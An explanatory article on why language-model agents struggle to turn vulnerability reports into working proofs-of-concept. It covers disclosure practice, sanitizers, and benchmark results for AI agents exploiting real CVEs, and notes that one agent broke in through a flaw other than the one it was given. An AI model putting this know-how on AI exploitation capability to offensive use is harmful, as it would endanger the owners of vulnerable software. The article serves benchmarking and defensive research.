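# Why producing a proof-of-concept from a bug report has been the hardest step for language-model agents

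## Bug reports, proofs-of-concept and how a reproduction is checked

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit. People outside a project usually learn of one through a bug report, a public description of the flaw with any steps and files the reporter included. The report may be a post on an issue tracker, an advisory from a vendor, or an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

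Bug reports can be wrong, so someone has to confirm them. The standard way is to reproduce the reported vulnerability, which means making it occur again in a controlled copy of the affected software. This requires a proof-of-concept (PoC), an input or script that shows the specific vulnerability exists by triggering it, usually causing a crash that a tool can detect. Researchers now measure how well AI systems built on language models do this work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

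### One report, from filing to fix

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates between the people who find vulnerabilities and the vendors who must fix them. It divides this process into phases, the first four of which are discovery, reporting, validation and triage, and remediation. An invented case shows what people do in each.

Ladle is an imaginary program, written in C, that reads recipe files and prints shopping lists. A line in a recipe may cancel an ingredient that an earlier line added. A user finds that Ladle 2.3 sometimes crashes while printing the list for a soup recipe that adds an onion and then cancels it. The user opens an issue on the project's tracker, gives the version number and operating system, describes the steps and attaches the recipe file.

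In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies published advice for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. The suggested minimum for a report is a summary of the vulnerability or a proof-of-concept (PoC), so a report can meet it without a PoC. An ideal report has a minimized PoC (one cut down to the parts that matter), a write-up and an assessment of the impact.

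The maintainer first has to find out whether the user is right. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* describes a vulnerability report as "basically an assertion" and treats replicating its main claims as an important step in handling the case. A PoC or steps to reproduce count in a report's favour, as do specifics about what is affected. CERT/CC warns that some reports give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the problem, in which case it advises the recipient to go back to the reporter and explain exactly what they tried.

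Ladle is now at version 2.5, so the maintainer fetches the source code of 2.3 and compiles it, matching the user's libraries and compiler settings as closely as the report allows. Small differences can hide a bug. *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, a guide for maintainers who use Google's free service for testing open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, warns that some bugs appear only in a 32-bit build and others only in a 64-bit one. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by packing the finished build into a container, a sealed environment that holds everything the software depends on, so that every attempt starts from the same state.

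The maintainer builds version 2.3 and runs it on the soup file, and the crash confirms the report. If the user had attached nothing, the maintainer would have had to write a recipe that causes the same crash, working from the description and the source code. This would take a few minutes for Ladle. In a large program, the input has to pass every check between the point where the program starts reading and the faulty line. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, identifies this as the difference between the task and ordinary bug-fixing, where the changes are often local.

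The maintainer then changes the code, rebuilds Ladle and runs it on the same soup file again, and this time the list prints. For bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, Google's system repeats that check automatically after the fix goes in and closes the issue within a day. CISA also recommends sending the patch to the reporter, who can confirm that it fixes the right problem.

### Memory errors and sanitizers

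Ladle's fault is a memory-safety bug, the type used in CyberGym and several similar benchmarks. A running program reserves blocks of memory, stores data in them and releases them when it has finished. In C and C++, the programmer manages most of this by hand. The US National Security Agency's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) describes memory-safety vulnerabilities as coding errors that let memory be accessed, written, allocated or deallocated in unintended ways. In a buffer overflow, the program accesses memory past the end of the block it reserved. In a use-after-free, it keeps using a block it has already released, as Ladle does with the onion. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory-safety bugs make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

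A memory error does not always cause a visible failure. The onion's old data may still be sitting where Ladle left it, in which case the program reads it and carries on, and this is why the user saw only occasional crashes. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop it and print a report when it misuses memory. The documentation for LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a widely used one, puts the typical cost at a twofold slowdown. For Ladle the report would look something like this, with the memory addresses left out:

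```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-use-after-free
READ of size 4
    #0 print_item    list.c:212
    #1 print_list    list.c:240
    #2 main          ladle.c:31
freed by:
    #0 cancel_item   list.c:140
previously allocated by:
    #0 add_item      list.c:88
```

The first line gives the type of error. The second shows that Ladle was reading four bytes. The numbered lines are the call stack, which lists the functions that were running at that moment, innermost first, with a file and line number for each. A use-after-free report has two more stacks, one for where the program released the memory and one for where it first reserved it. A programmer can learn a great deal from the sanitizer report about where the fault lies, but it does not contain the soup file. Someone who has only this report must still work out what recipe would lead Ladle to line 212.

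AddressSanitizer stops at the first error it detects because, according to LLVM, anything a program prints after corrupting its memory may be misleading. LLVM also says the tool produces no false alarms, which makes it useful for checking a reproduction, since any report means a memory error occurred. A run without a report is weaker evidence that no error occurred, because each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error. Under Google's guide, maintainers build with whichever sanitizer fits the bug.

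Ladle can open a file by itself, but much of the code that people test consists of libraries, which do nothing until another program calls them. Testers therefore use a harness, a set of prepared commands or a small entry program that passes an input to the software under test. OSS-Fuzz works by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its harnesses are called fuzz targets, and each issue it files includes a file of the exact bytes that the fuzz target received. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from public CVE entries, provides a broader harness that lets an AI system build a project, run a PoC and test a patch without searching for the right commands each time.

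### A crash before the patch and none after it

Suppose a stranger sends in a different recipe and says that it triggers the onion bug, and Ladle 2.3 crashes on it. The crash proves that Ladle has a bug, but the program may have several, and a file meant to trigger one can easily trigger another. Since the sanitizer stops the program at the first error, Ladle might never reach the onion bug.

In *CyberGym*, Wang and colleagues accept a PoC only if it causes a sanitizer crash in the version from just before the patch and none in the version from just after. If fixing a bug makes the crash go away, the crash very probably came from that bug. The check doesn't require an expert to read the input or a language model to judge it, so a benchmark can apply it to thousands of attempts. This is largely why it became the usual test.

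Past vulnerabilities also supply nearly everything the test needs. When OSS-Fuzz finds a bug, it keeps the input that triggered it and retries that input on each day's version of the project until the bug no longer appears. Wang and colleagues used binary search on the last day's changes to find the patch, which is the first change after which the input no longer triggered the bug. The code just before and just after the patch gives the two versions, and the stored input becomes the reference PoC, the known working answer that a benchmark holds back. They then reran every reference PoC on both versions to confirm that each task has a solution.

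Lee and colleagues judge PoCs a little differently in SEC-bench, where the sanitizer must report the expected type of error at the expected place in the vulnerable version. To check a repair, they test the patched version, which must compile and must no longer trigger the sanitizer when run with the original PoC.

Either rule can give the wrong result. The before-and-after test works only if the patch is complete and fixes one thing, and Wang and colleagues removed cases where the developers' note on the change described more than one fix. Matching on type and place could reject an input that reaches the right bug by an unusual route. Mistakes by the grader, meaning the rule or model that makes the decision, can shift published success rates.

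### A crash is not yet an attack

The soup file only makes Ladle crash, which is all the maintainer needs but is of very little use to an attacker. An exploit goes further and achieves an attacker's aim, such as running the attacker's own code on the computer of anyone who opens the recipe. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction in *Expected Exploitability*, where they tried to predict which vulnerabilities would acquire working exploits. They described PoCs as crashing or hanging the target and often being unusable directly as weapons, while a functional exploit achieves the full security impact. Every exploit has to trigger the vulnerability first, so a PoC is a step towards an exploit.

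The work needed to turn a triggering input into an attack varies from bug to bug. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" and present a separate benchmark for this work, in which the AI system is given a triggering input at the start. People who report bugs in good faith have no reason to develop them into attacks. CISA's guide asks vendors to limit researchers to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm that a vulnerability exists.

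Published work often blurs "proof-of-concept" and "exploit". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard severity scale, has a level called "Proof-of-Concept" whose definition, as given in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, refers to "proof-of-concept exploit code". Lee and colleagues named the part of their system that makes PoCs the "exploiter", yet *ExploitGym* lists both SEC-bench and CyberGym as benchmarks that do not test exploitation. A PoC may also be called a reproducer, a testcase or a proof-of-vulnerability. *ExploitBench* (2026) criticizes published evaluations for reducing the whole path from first crash to finished attack to a single pass or fail. A claim that an AI system "exploited" a given share of known vulnerabilities may therefore mean only that it crashed that share of the programs, and readers can find out by looking at what the grader checked.

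### Agents, scaffolds and the three steps

The systems under test are agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands), reading code, running programs and revising their attempts. Given the Ladle report without its attachment, an agent might open list.c, write a recipe, run Ladle on it, get an ordinary shopping list, then change something and try again. CyberGym's main task has this form. The agent gets a text description of the vulnerability, the source code from before the patch and a working copy of the program. Each time it submits an input, it gets back the program's output and exit code, a number that shows whether the program ended normally.

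The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so a benchmark score reflects both the model and the scaffold. The AI company Anthropic makes this point in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the machinery that runs the tests an "evaluation harness". Neither is a fuzz target, and it is less confusing to keep "harness" for the code that feeds inputs to the software being tested. Anthropic adds that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the solve rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks on which the grader accepts the agent's result, can vary between runs.

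The comparison between steps comes from SEC-bench. To turn CVE entries into test cases, Lee and colleagues divided the maintainer's work among three agents, managed by a fourth. Each of the three starts only if the one before it has succeeded. The builder compiles the vulnerable version and passes on a build script, a list of required libraries and any corrections needed to compile it. The exploiter has to deliver a working PoC and the commands that run it. It may take the PoC from the bug report, adapt one that no longer works, or write one from scratch if the report has none. The fixer looks for the developers' changes that repair the vulnerability and combines them into a single patch, or writes its own if those changes are missing or fail. It then checks that the patch stops the PoC from working.

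In 2025 Lee and colleagues called the exploiter's step, producing the PoC, "the most difficult" of the three. The original question was why an agent has more trouble with this step than with building the software or fixing the bug.

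## Why reports so often lack a usable proof-of-concept

Lee and colleagues blamed the exploiter's low success partly on the bug reports, which may contain no PoC, or a wrong or outdated one. People had the same trouble with bug reports long before language models were used for this task.

### How many vulnerabilities have a public PoC

Lee and colleagues wrote in their paper introducing SEC-bench that only 4.2% of 75,807 CVE entries had public exploit code within a year. The number comes from *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020), but it covers the full six years of that study, not one year. Householder and colleagues found public exploits for 3,164 of the entries over those six years, using two common repositories of exploit data. They estimated 4.1% for the first 365 days. The two percentages are close because most exploits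 that appear at all appear quickly, with a median delay of two days.

A wider search found PoCs for a much larger share of vulnerabilities. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 PoC reports (PoCs together with the text that explains them) from 13 platforms. Of the 234,982 CVE entries that existed in July 2024, 21.1% had at least one report in this collection.

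Much of the gap between 4% and 21% is probably because the groups counted different things. Dang and colleagues included public bug trackers, and Red Hat's alone supplied more than a third of their collection. Nearly a third of their PoC reports contain no program, only steps to follow or text to type in.

The 21.1% figure may be too low, because Dang and colleagues matched reports to vulnerabilities by CVE identifier, and only 18.5% of the reports carried one. Some authors published before the identifier existed and never added it. Other PoCs have disappeared from the web. The US National Vulnerability Database still has 11,222 links to SecurityFocus, which has shut down. Some PoCs are deliberately kept private, because a vendor may need time to fix the flaw and a public PoC would help attackers in the meantime.

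The share varies by type of bug. It is 43.8% for code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run text as code, and 28.1% for use-after-free, the fault in Ladle. It is only 10.3% for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory outside the block it reserved. Dang and colleagues suggest that PoCs for these bugs are harder to write because the bugs often cause no crash. Out-of-bounds reads are also among the most common types in SEC-bench.

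### Reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand

A count of public PoCs doesn't show whether they work. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*. They drew a random sample of 368 memory-error vulnerabilities in Linux software from 17 years of reports, 291 with a CVE entry and 77 without. Five analysts, who had already discovered more than 20 vulnerabilities themselves, spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce them.

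For the first 1,600 hours they followed strict rules, so that the results would depend on the reports and not on the analysts' talent. They could use only the report and the pages linked from it. If a detail was missing, they used a default, such as a Linux release from around the year of the report or the standard commands for compiling the software. The vulnerable version and the PoC had no default, so an attempt failed automatically if either was missing. Mu and colleagues set this rule for the PoC because they thought it "extremely difficult to infer the PoC based on the vulnerability description alone". In CyberGym's main task, agents have to do almost exactly this, with the source code to help them.

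Under these rules, the analysts reproduced 202 of the 368 vulnerabilities, or 54.9%. When they could use only one website, their success rate fell to between 4.5% (SecurityTracker) and 43.8% (OpenWall). Often the PoC was on another page. Of the 195 CVE cases with a page on Red Hat's tracker, 154 had no PoC there. After the analysts followed every link, through 4,694 pages, only 17 of the 291 CVE cases still lacked one.

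The table shows how many cases in each group were still missing a detail at that point.

| Missing detail | Of the 202 reproduced | Of the 166 not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Installation options | 195 (96.5%) | 155 (93.4%) |
| Software configuration | 190 (94.1%) | 133 (80.1%) |
| How to tell that it worked | 45 (22.3%) | 87 (52.4%) |
| Operating system | 35 (17.3%) | 49 (29.5%) |
| How to run the PoC | 14 (6.9%) | 83 (50.0%) |
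| The PoC itself | 0 | 43 (25.9%) |
| Software version | 0 | 1 (0.6%) |

Few reports included the installation options, but the analysts could usually guess them. They were much less successful when a report didn't explain how to run the proof-of-concept. The zero success rate for reports without a proof-of-concept means little, because the rules made success impossible without one.

The analysts then dropped the rules and spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures, about 12 hours each, compared with three to five in the first round. They debugged the software, read its source code, tried other operating systems and searched the web. This raised the number of reproduced vulnerabilities to 353, or 95.9%. None of the five analysts could reproduce the remaining 15. Mu and colleagues found that the problem was the default way of running the PoC in 74 cases, the default installation options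 in 43, and the PoC itself in 38.

The second round took so long because it is hard to tell why a program didn't crash. The cause could be the operating system, the compiler options, how the PoC was run or the PoC itself, and the analysts often had to try one combination after another. In 31 of the 38 cases with a PoC problem, they recovered or repaired the PoC by reading example code from reports of other vulnerabilities.

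Mu and colleagues also asked 43 security professionals from other institutions which details reports often leave out. The most common answers were the PoC (15 people) and the method of triggering the bug (13).

Comparing these results with those of agents requires caution for two reasons. Mu and colleagues accepted any crash as a success, a looser standard than CyberGym's before-and-after test, so a few of the 353 may be different bugs. They also found that setting up the environment and compiling the software took the most time in the first round, which seems to contradict the ranking in SEC-bench. But the analysts weren't writing PoCs in that round, so the study doesn't show which step is harder for people.

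Lee and colleagues cite Mu and colleagues for the claim that nearly 40% of disclosures lack a working PoC or need manual repair, but the cited study gives no such figure. The nearest is the 37.5% of CVE cases that failed in the first round, and many of those failed for other reasons, such as missing instructions for running a working PoC. Adding the 43 cases without a PoC to the 33 PoC files in which the analysts fixed errors gives a closer estimate of 76 cases, or about a fifth of the sample, and fewer if any case is counted twice.

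### What PoC reports leave out

Dang and colleagues studied reports that already had a PoC, across a wider range of software. They built a tool to label the parts of a PoC report and ran it on about 456,000 reports. Nearly all had a title, and more than 90% had an author and a date. The software version appeared in 81.6% and the test platform in 72.3%, but only 58.0% included steps for triggering the vulnerability. Just 0.8% described what a successful run looks like. Dang and colleagues point out that no database requires this description and that many accept only text, which rules out a screenshot or video.

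Submission forms seem to make reports more complete. Reports in Red Hat's tracker, where reporters fill in set fields, contained 80.5% of the parts on average, compared with 22.7% on OpenWall, which accepts text in any format. OpenWall was still the best single source in the 2018 study, so free-form reports can be useful. Merging reports of the same vulnerability from three databases raised the share with a test platform from 45.0% to 99.8%. The share with triggering steps rose only from 42.9% to 66.5%, so about a third still didn't explain how to trigger the bug.

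For the reproduction trial, Dang and colleagues randomly picked 150 CVE entries that had a PoC report. The sample covered 32 vulnerability types and had 327 PoC reports in total. The paper lists eight participants in one place and ten in another. The participants worked in two groups, which each attempted all 150 vulnerabilities and retried those where their results differed.

Using only the PoC reports, the participants reproduced 42 of the 150 vulnerabilities (28.0%). Dang and colleagues give reasons for 71 of the 108 failures. In 47 cases the report was incomplete, and in 16 the participants had trouble setting up the environment. Only a few involved errors or odd output when the PoC ran.

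The participants then added information they had found or worked out, and reproduced 76 more, bringing the total to 118, or 78.7%. Of these 76, they reproduced 27 by combining reports from different sites and 37 by asking a language model to suggest missing details, such as a suitable operating system. They reproduced another nine with the help of a model's explanation of error messages, and the last three by adapting the PoC to newer software. Language models were useful for reproduction by 2025, though here a person was asking the questions and somebody had already published a PoC.

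PoCs written as code worked much more often than those that relied on a person carrying out steps. Of the 83 vulnerabilities with a PoC in code, the PoC worked straight away for 34 and never worked for four. The other 67 had PoCs with manual steps, which worked straight away for eight and never worked for 28. Dang and colleagues think people who write out steps tend to assume an expert reader and leave out things that seem obvious.

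Of the 32 vulnerabilities that nobody could reproduce, 22 could not be reproduced because of the environment. In eight of those the vulnerable version was no longer available, and in six the software was closed-source. Benchmarks such as CyberGym contain no cases like these because they supply the vulnerable program ready to run, which leaves the agent mostly with the task of producing the PoC.

### What a missing, incomplete, obsolete or wrong PoC leaves to do

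If the Ladle user had attached nothing, the maintainer would have had to write the whole recipe file. An incomplete PoC leaves less to invent. The user might attach the soup file without the command that runs it, or the soup file might refer to a second file that the user forgot to attach. Mu and colleagues found several PoCs that only generated the triggering file, and the reports didn't explain what to do with it. In such cases, the person reproducing the bug has to know how people normally use the software. Missing files can be worse, and the analysts spent days and sometimes weeks finding or recreating them.

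An obsolete PoC worked once, so the task is to find out what has changed since. For example, the soup file may have crashed Ladle 2.3 with the libraries available at the time, but a newer library may now handle the cancelled onion differently. The maintainer can either rebuild the old environment or adapt the file to the new one. Dang and colleagues ran into this problem with Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux kernel flaw from 2016, whose PoC failed because of a compiler incompatibility that the report didn't mention.

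Even the right version number may not be enough to reproduce a vulnerability. Mu and colleagues tried to reproduce three vulnerabilities in coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands. The report named version 8.6, but the flaws existed only in copies that included a patch by SUSE, a Linux distributor, so a correct PoC would not crash the official 8.6. In another case, a vulnerability in the programming language PHP appeared only if PHP had been compiled with a particular graphics library.

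A wrong PoC may need only a small repair. Some of the 33 that Mu and colleagues fixed had a simple syntax error or damaged characters. Other PoCs can never work, because the author misunderstood the bug or made the whole thing up. The maintainer then has to discover that the supplied PoC is worthless before writing one from scratch. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) describes how such PoCs waste the time of people who write rules for detecting attacks. They may spend hours building a test environment and debugging code that never worked. If they trust the code, the resulting rule may flag harmless traffic and miss real attacks.

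Some fake PoCs are meant to harm whoever runs them. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that found hundreds of malicious or fake PoCs on the code-sharing site GitHub. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025), by the researchers who conducted that survey, returns to the problem of identifying the malicious ones.

It's hard to tell which of these problems a PoC has, because the program can run without crashing whether the PoC is incomplete, obsolete or wrong. The sensible next step depends on the problem, since an obsolete PoC is worth keeping and a fake one is not. A bad PoC can also waste time, which is one disadvantage compared with having none.

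### React2Shell, December 2025

React is a popular library for building websites, and parts of it can run on the server. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson told Meta about a flaw in the server-side part. The React project and Vercel, the company behind the related framework Next.js, disclosed it on 3 December and released a patch. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, had the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and soon became known as React2Shell. Davidson held back the details to give people time to install the patch.

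Supposed PoCs were spreading within hours. That same evening, California time, Davidson (2025) warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many were not genuine. The fake ones worked only if a website's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, which would be unsafe on any version of React. The real flaw could be exploited without that mistake. Testing the fake PoCs before and after patching React should have exposed them, because they would still have worked after the patch.

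News reports and even some vulnerability databases repeated them anyway. Davidson worried about false negatives, since a company might try one of these PoCs on its own site, see nothing happen and conclude that the site was safe. That mistake was especially risky then, because Amazon Web Services had confirmed that groups linked to Chinese state interests were among those attempting attacks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reported.

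The patch caused some of the confusion. Researchers often study a patch to find the flaw in the old code, but this one was about 700 lines long and, according to the security company Miggo, mixed the real fix with many unrelated changes. People focused on suspicious-looking code that had nothing to do with the flaw.

Language models added to the number of unusable exploits. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) describes the first wave as "almost entirely useless AI-generated exploits". Baines works at VulnCheck, which reviews public exploits by hand. A working PoC appeared on the afternoon of 4 December, which Davidson estimates was about 30 hours after the disclosure, and other developers began to build on it. By noon on 10 December, a week after the disclosure, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits on GitHub and blocked 127, so about half of those it had reviewed were still unusable.

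React2Shell was an extreme case, with more exploits than VulnCheck had ever reviewed for one vulnerability. Most vulnerabilities attract far less attention. Dang and colleagues found PoC reports for 13.9% of the vulnerabilities in the highest severity class and only 4.1% of those in the lowest, so a minor bug in an obscure library usually has no published PoC.

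## Web vulnerabilities and what the report supplies

When nobody has published a PoC, an agent has to work from the description of the vulnerability and whatever else it can find. Several studies have measured how well agents do with a description, mostly on web applications, and an early one reported very high success.

A flaw in a website rarely causes a crash. Suppose Ladle also had a website where people keep their recipes, and a missing check let any visitor delete other people's recipes. A PoC would be a request that deletes a stranger's recipe. The site would keep running, and a sanitizer would report nothing. To check the PoC, a tester would have to look in the database to see whether the recipe was gone, and other flaws would need different checks. Triggering a web flaw often gives an attacker something useful straight away, so the line between a PoC and an exploit is less clear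 than for memory errors.

The same few types of flaw come up in most of these studies. SQL injection lets a visitor's text reach the database as a command, and command injection does the same with the server's operating system. In cross-site scripting (XSS), a page runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

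### GPT-4 and 15 vulnerabilities

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 public vulnerabilities. Fourteen had CVE entries and one came from an academic paper. Most were in web applications, but the set also included flaws in a Python package and in container management software. The agent could read the CVE description, browse and search the web, run commands and write code. The researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

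The GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 87%, in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none, though the scanners couldn't run on several of the targets. When the researchers removed the vulnerability description, GPT-4 exploited only one, or 7%.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of those five. The description therefore probably helped the agent attack the flaw as well as find it. This complicates the conclusion Fang and colleagues drew from their tests, that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

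The sample is so small that one vulnerability moves the result by almost seven percentage points. It also leaves out CVEs that the researchers couldn't reproduce, in some cases because the description was too vague, so the remaining descriptions were probably better than average. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* that the selection criteria are unclear and that nobody can check the result independently without the prompts, which Fang and colleagues left out of their paper at OpenAI's request.

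Because the agent could search the web, it may also have found exploits that other people had already published. Fang and colleagues report no check for this. The agent is less likely to have relied on memorized exploits, since 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those 11. The 87% success rate is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date and larger tests in 2025 found much lower rates even for newer models.

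### Forty critical flaws in running websites

Three of the four researchers behind the GPT-4 test also worked on one of the larger tests, *CVE-Bench*. In that paper, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier work, including the GPT-4 test, for its limited range of tasks and attacks. They collected 40 web CVEs with severity scores of at least 9.0 out of 10. They typically spent 5 to 24 hours on each, setting up the application and reproducing the flaw.

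Agents received the address of a running copy of the application, so they did not have to build it. In one setting they also received the short description from the National Vulnerability Database, and in the other they had to find a flaw themselves. An attack counted if a program running alongside the application detected any of eight results, such as taking the site offline, changing its database or logging in as the administrator.

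Zhu and colleagues ran three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with up to five attempts per task. The abstract gives a best success rate of 13%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this was with or without the description. The introduction says it was with the description. The results section says it was without, and gives 25% for runs with the description, which would still be far below 87%. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists 12.5% with the description and 10% without, which supports the introduction.

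If those figures are right, the description made surprisingly little difference, probably in part because of the scoring rule. One of the agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description, because it then looked for flaws easier than the reported one. In another run, AutoGPT had the description of one SQL injection flaw but got in through a different one, in the login form. CVE-Bench counts this as a success, although the agent didn't exploit the reported flaw.

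Most of the failures that Zhu and colleagues list come from a lack of skill. Agents tried too few kinds of attack, misused their tools or wasted steps on the grading server.

Newer models do much better. *CyberEvolver* cites a 90% result for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks. OpenAI used the first version of the benchmark, which had scoring flaws that later versions corrected, so the 90% may be somewhat too high.

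### One hundred flaws with more and more information

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues published an experiment that varied the information given to the models while keeping the vulnerabilities the same. They assembled 100 CVEs in web applications written in PHP and spent more than 600 hours building working copies. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, then wrote PoCs, which the researchers ran by hand. A vulnerability counted only if all three of a model's attempts worked, a much stricter rule than the one behind the 87%, which required only one success in five attempts.

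| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and all the relevant functions | 38% | 54% |
| The same, plus guided reasoning, examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

Each model succeeded on eight CVEs from the description alone. In three cases, the description included details of how to exploit the flaw. In the other five, it clearly identified the cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter, and the code had no further defences. A typical description includes neither exploitation details nor a clearly identified cause.

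Zhao and colleagues then looked at why the models failed when given the description, the patch and the changed files. The most common gap was navigation context, their term for how to get from a public page to the vulnerable code. On the Ladle website, for example, the faulty delete function might run only after a visitor opens a particular recipe and chooses a particular option. Navigation context was missing in 81.0% of GPT-4o's failures and 86.4% of DeepSeek-R1's. Details of the flaw itself were missing in 60.8% and 66.7%, respectively, and some failures lacked both.

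Even when the models had all the code they needed, GPT-4o failed to pick out the relevant parts 24.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 18.9%. When they did pick out the right parts, about a third of the time each model still failed to work out an input that met all the conditions.

Giving the models only the relevant functions, rather than the whole files, raised success rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues think the surrounding code distracts the models.

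Whether GPT-4o gained more from the relevant functions or from guidance depended on the type of flaw. For CSRF, the relevant functions raised its success rate from 18% to 59%, and guidance then added only 12 points. A PoC for CSRF is a forged request, so most of the work is finding the right address and parameters. For XSS, the functions raised the rate only from 23% to 32%, and guidance then raised it to 71%. An XSS input has to fit the page around it and get past the site's filters, which takes more reasoning.

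The results in the last two rows of the table depended on a lot of human help. The researchers extracted the relevant functions from the source code by hand, and even in the best setting people still ran the PoCs and judged whether they worked. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to what an unaided agent could have done in 2025.

### Building the site, logging in and triggering the flaw

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents much less help. They compared 20 agents on three vulnerabilities, then tested the three best (OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI) on 80 web CVEs in six programming languages. They ran each agent with three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the full task, an agent received only the source code and the CVE description, and had to get the application running, find the flaw and produce a PoC.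 The researchers checked by hand whether the PoC triggered the flaw.

The best of the nine combinations of agent and model, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, completed the full task for 22.5% of the vulnerabilities within three attempts. Liu and colleagues also tested each stage separately, giving the agent correct results from the earlier stages so that a failure at one stage wouldn't cause a failure at the next. The table shows the range across all nine combinations.

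| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Get the application running | 20.0% | 38.8% |
| Name the vulnerable line within three guesses | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Write a PoC that runs without errors | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Write a PoC that triggers the flaw | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| Full task, within three attempts | 10.0% | 22.5% |

All nine combinations had more trouble triggering the flaw than getting the application running, even though they started the PoC stage with a working application and the exact location of the flaw. Lee and colleagues reported the same order of difficulty for SEC-bench, which covers a very different kind of software.

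With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands wrote PoCs that ran in 70.0% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%. On the web, a script can easily run without triggering the flaw. A script for the Ladle website, for example, might send its request, receive only the login page and finish normally. The agent then has to notice that the attempt failed and work out why.

Applications with several components caused some of the trouble. A website may need a database with the right data in it, a separate program for the pages that visitors see, and other services in between. Liu and colleagues found that OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced none of the SQL injection flaws, which all require a database, and got the application running for only 8% of them. Its best result by type of flaw was 63%, for prototype pollution, a flaw in JavaScript code that lets an attacker change properties shared by many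 objects. These cases were in libraries, which an agent only has to install. The percentages imply only eight prototype pollution cases and 12 SQL injection cases, so the exact figures mean little, but the contrast is large.

Logging in was another obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested 12 SQL injection vulnerabilities in three ways. When they supplied a login token, which proves to the site that the user has logged in, the nine combinations triggered the flaw in 50% of cases on average. When they told the agents to log in for themselves, the average was 28%. With no information about logging in, it was 3%, and six of the nine combinations triggered nothing. (The paper gives the drop from supplied tokens to logging in alone as 33.3%, which doesn't match its own table.)

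In a test on 10 vulnerabilities, turning on Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning mode raised the rate at which OpenHands found the right file from 40% to 70%, but didn't increase any agent's success at triggering the flaw.

The rules of the experiment made logging in harder than it had to be. Liu and colleagues made the agents do everything from the command line, without a browser, and limited the full task to an hour and $5. An agent that could click through a site as a person does might have avoided many of these failures.

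### How far success depends on the dataset

Later systems succeed more often, but their success rates vary greatly with the software under test. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, ran their system CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. The system had to rebuild the vulnerable software as well as produce a PoC, using whatever descriptions, advisories and patches it could retrieve. It reproduced 428 of the CVEs, or 51%, within three runs. It also wrote the program that checked each PoC, and a language model had to approve that program. Ullah and colleagues examined only 50 of the successes by hand, so some of the 428 may be mistaken.

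CVE-GENIE reproduced 72.8% of the CVEs in libraries and frameworks but 44.6% of those in web applications. Most runs that exhausted their time or money budget involved web applications for which there was too little information about the flaw or how to install the software. The system reproduced none of the CVEs in the forum software Discourse, because the installation instructions were on an external site that it couldn't open.

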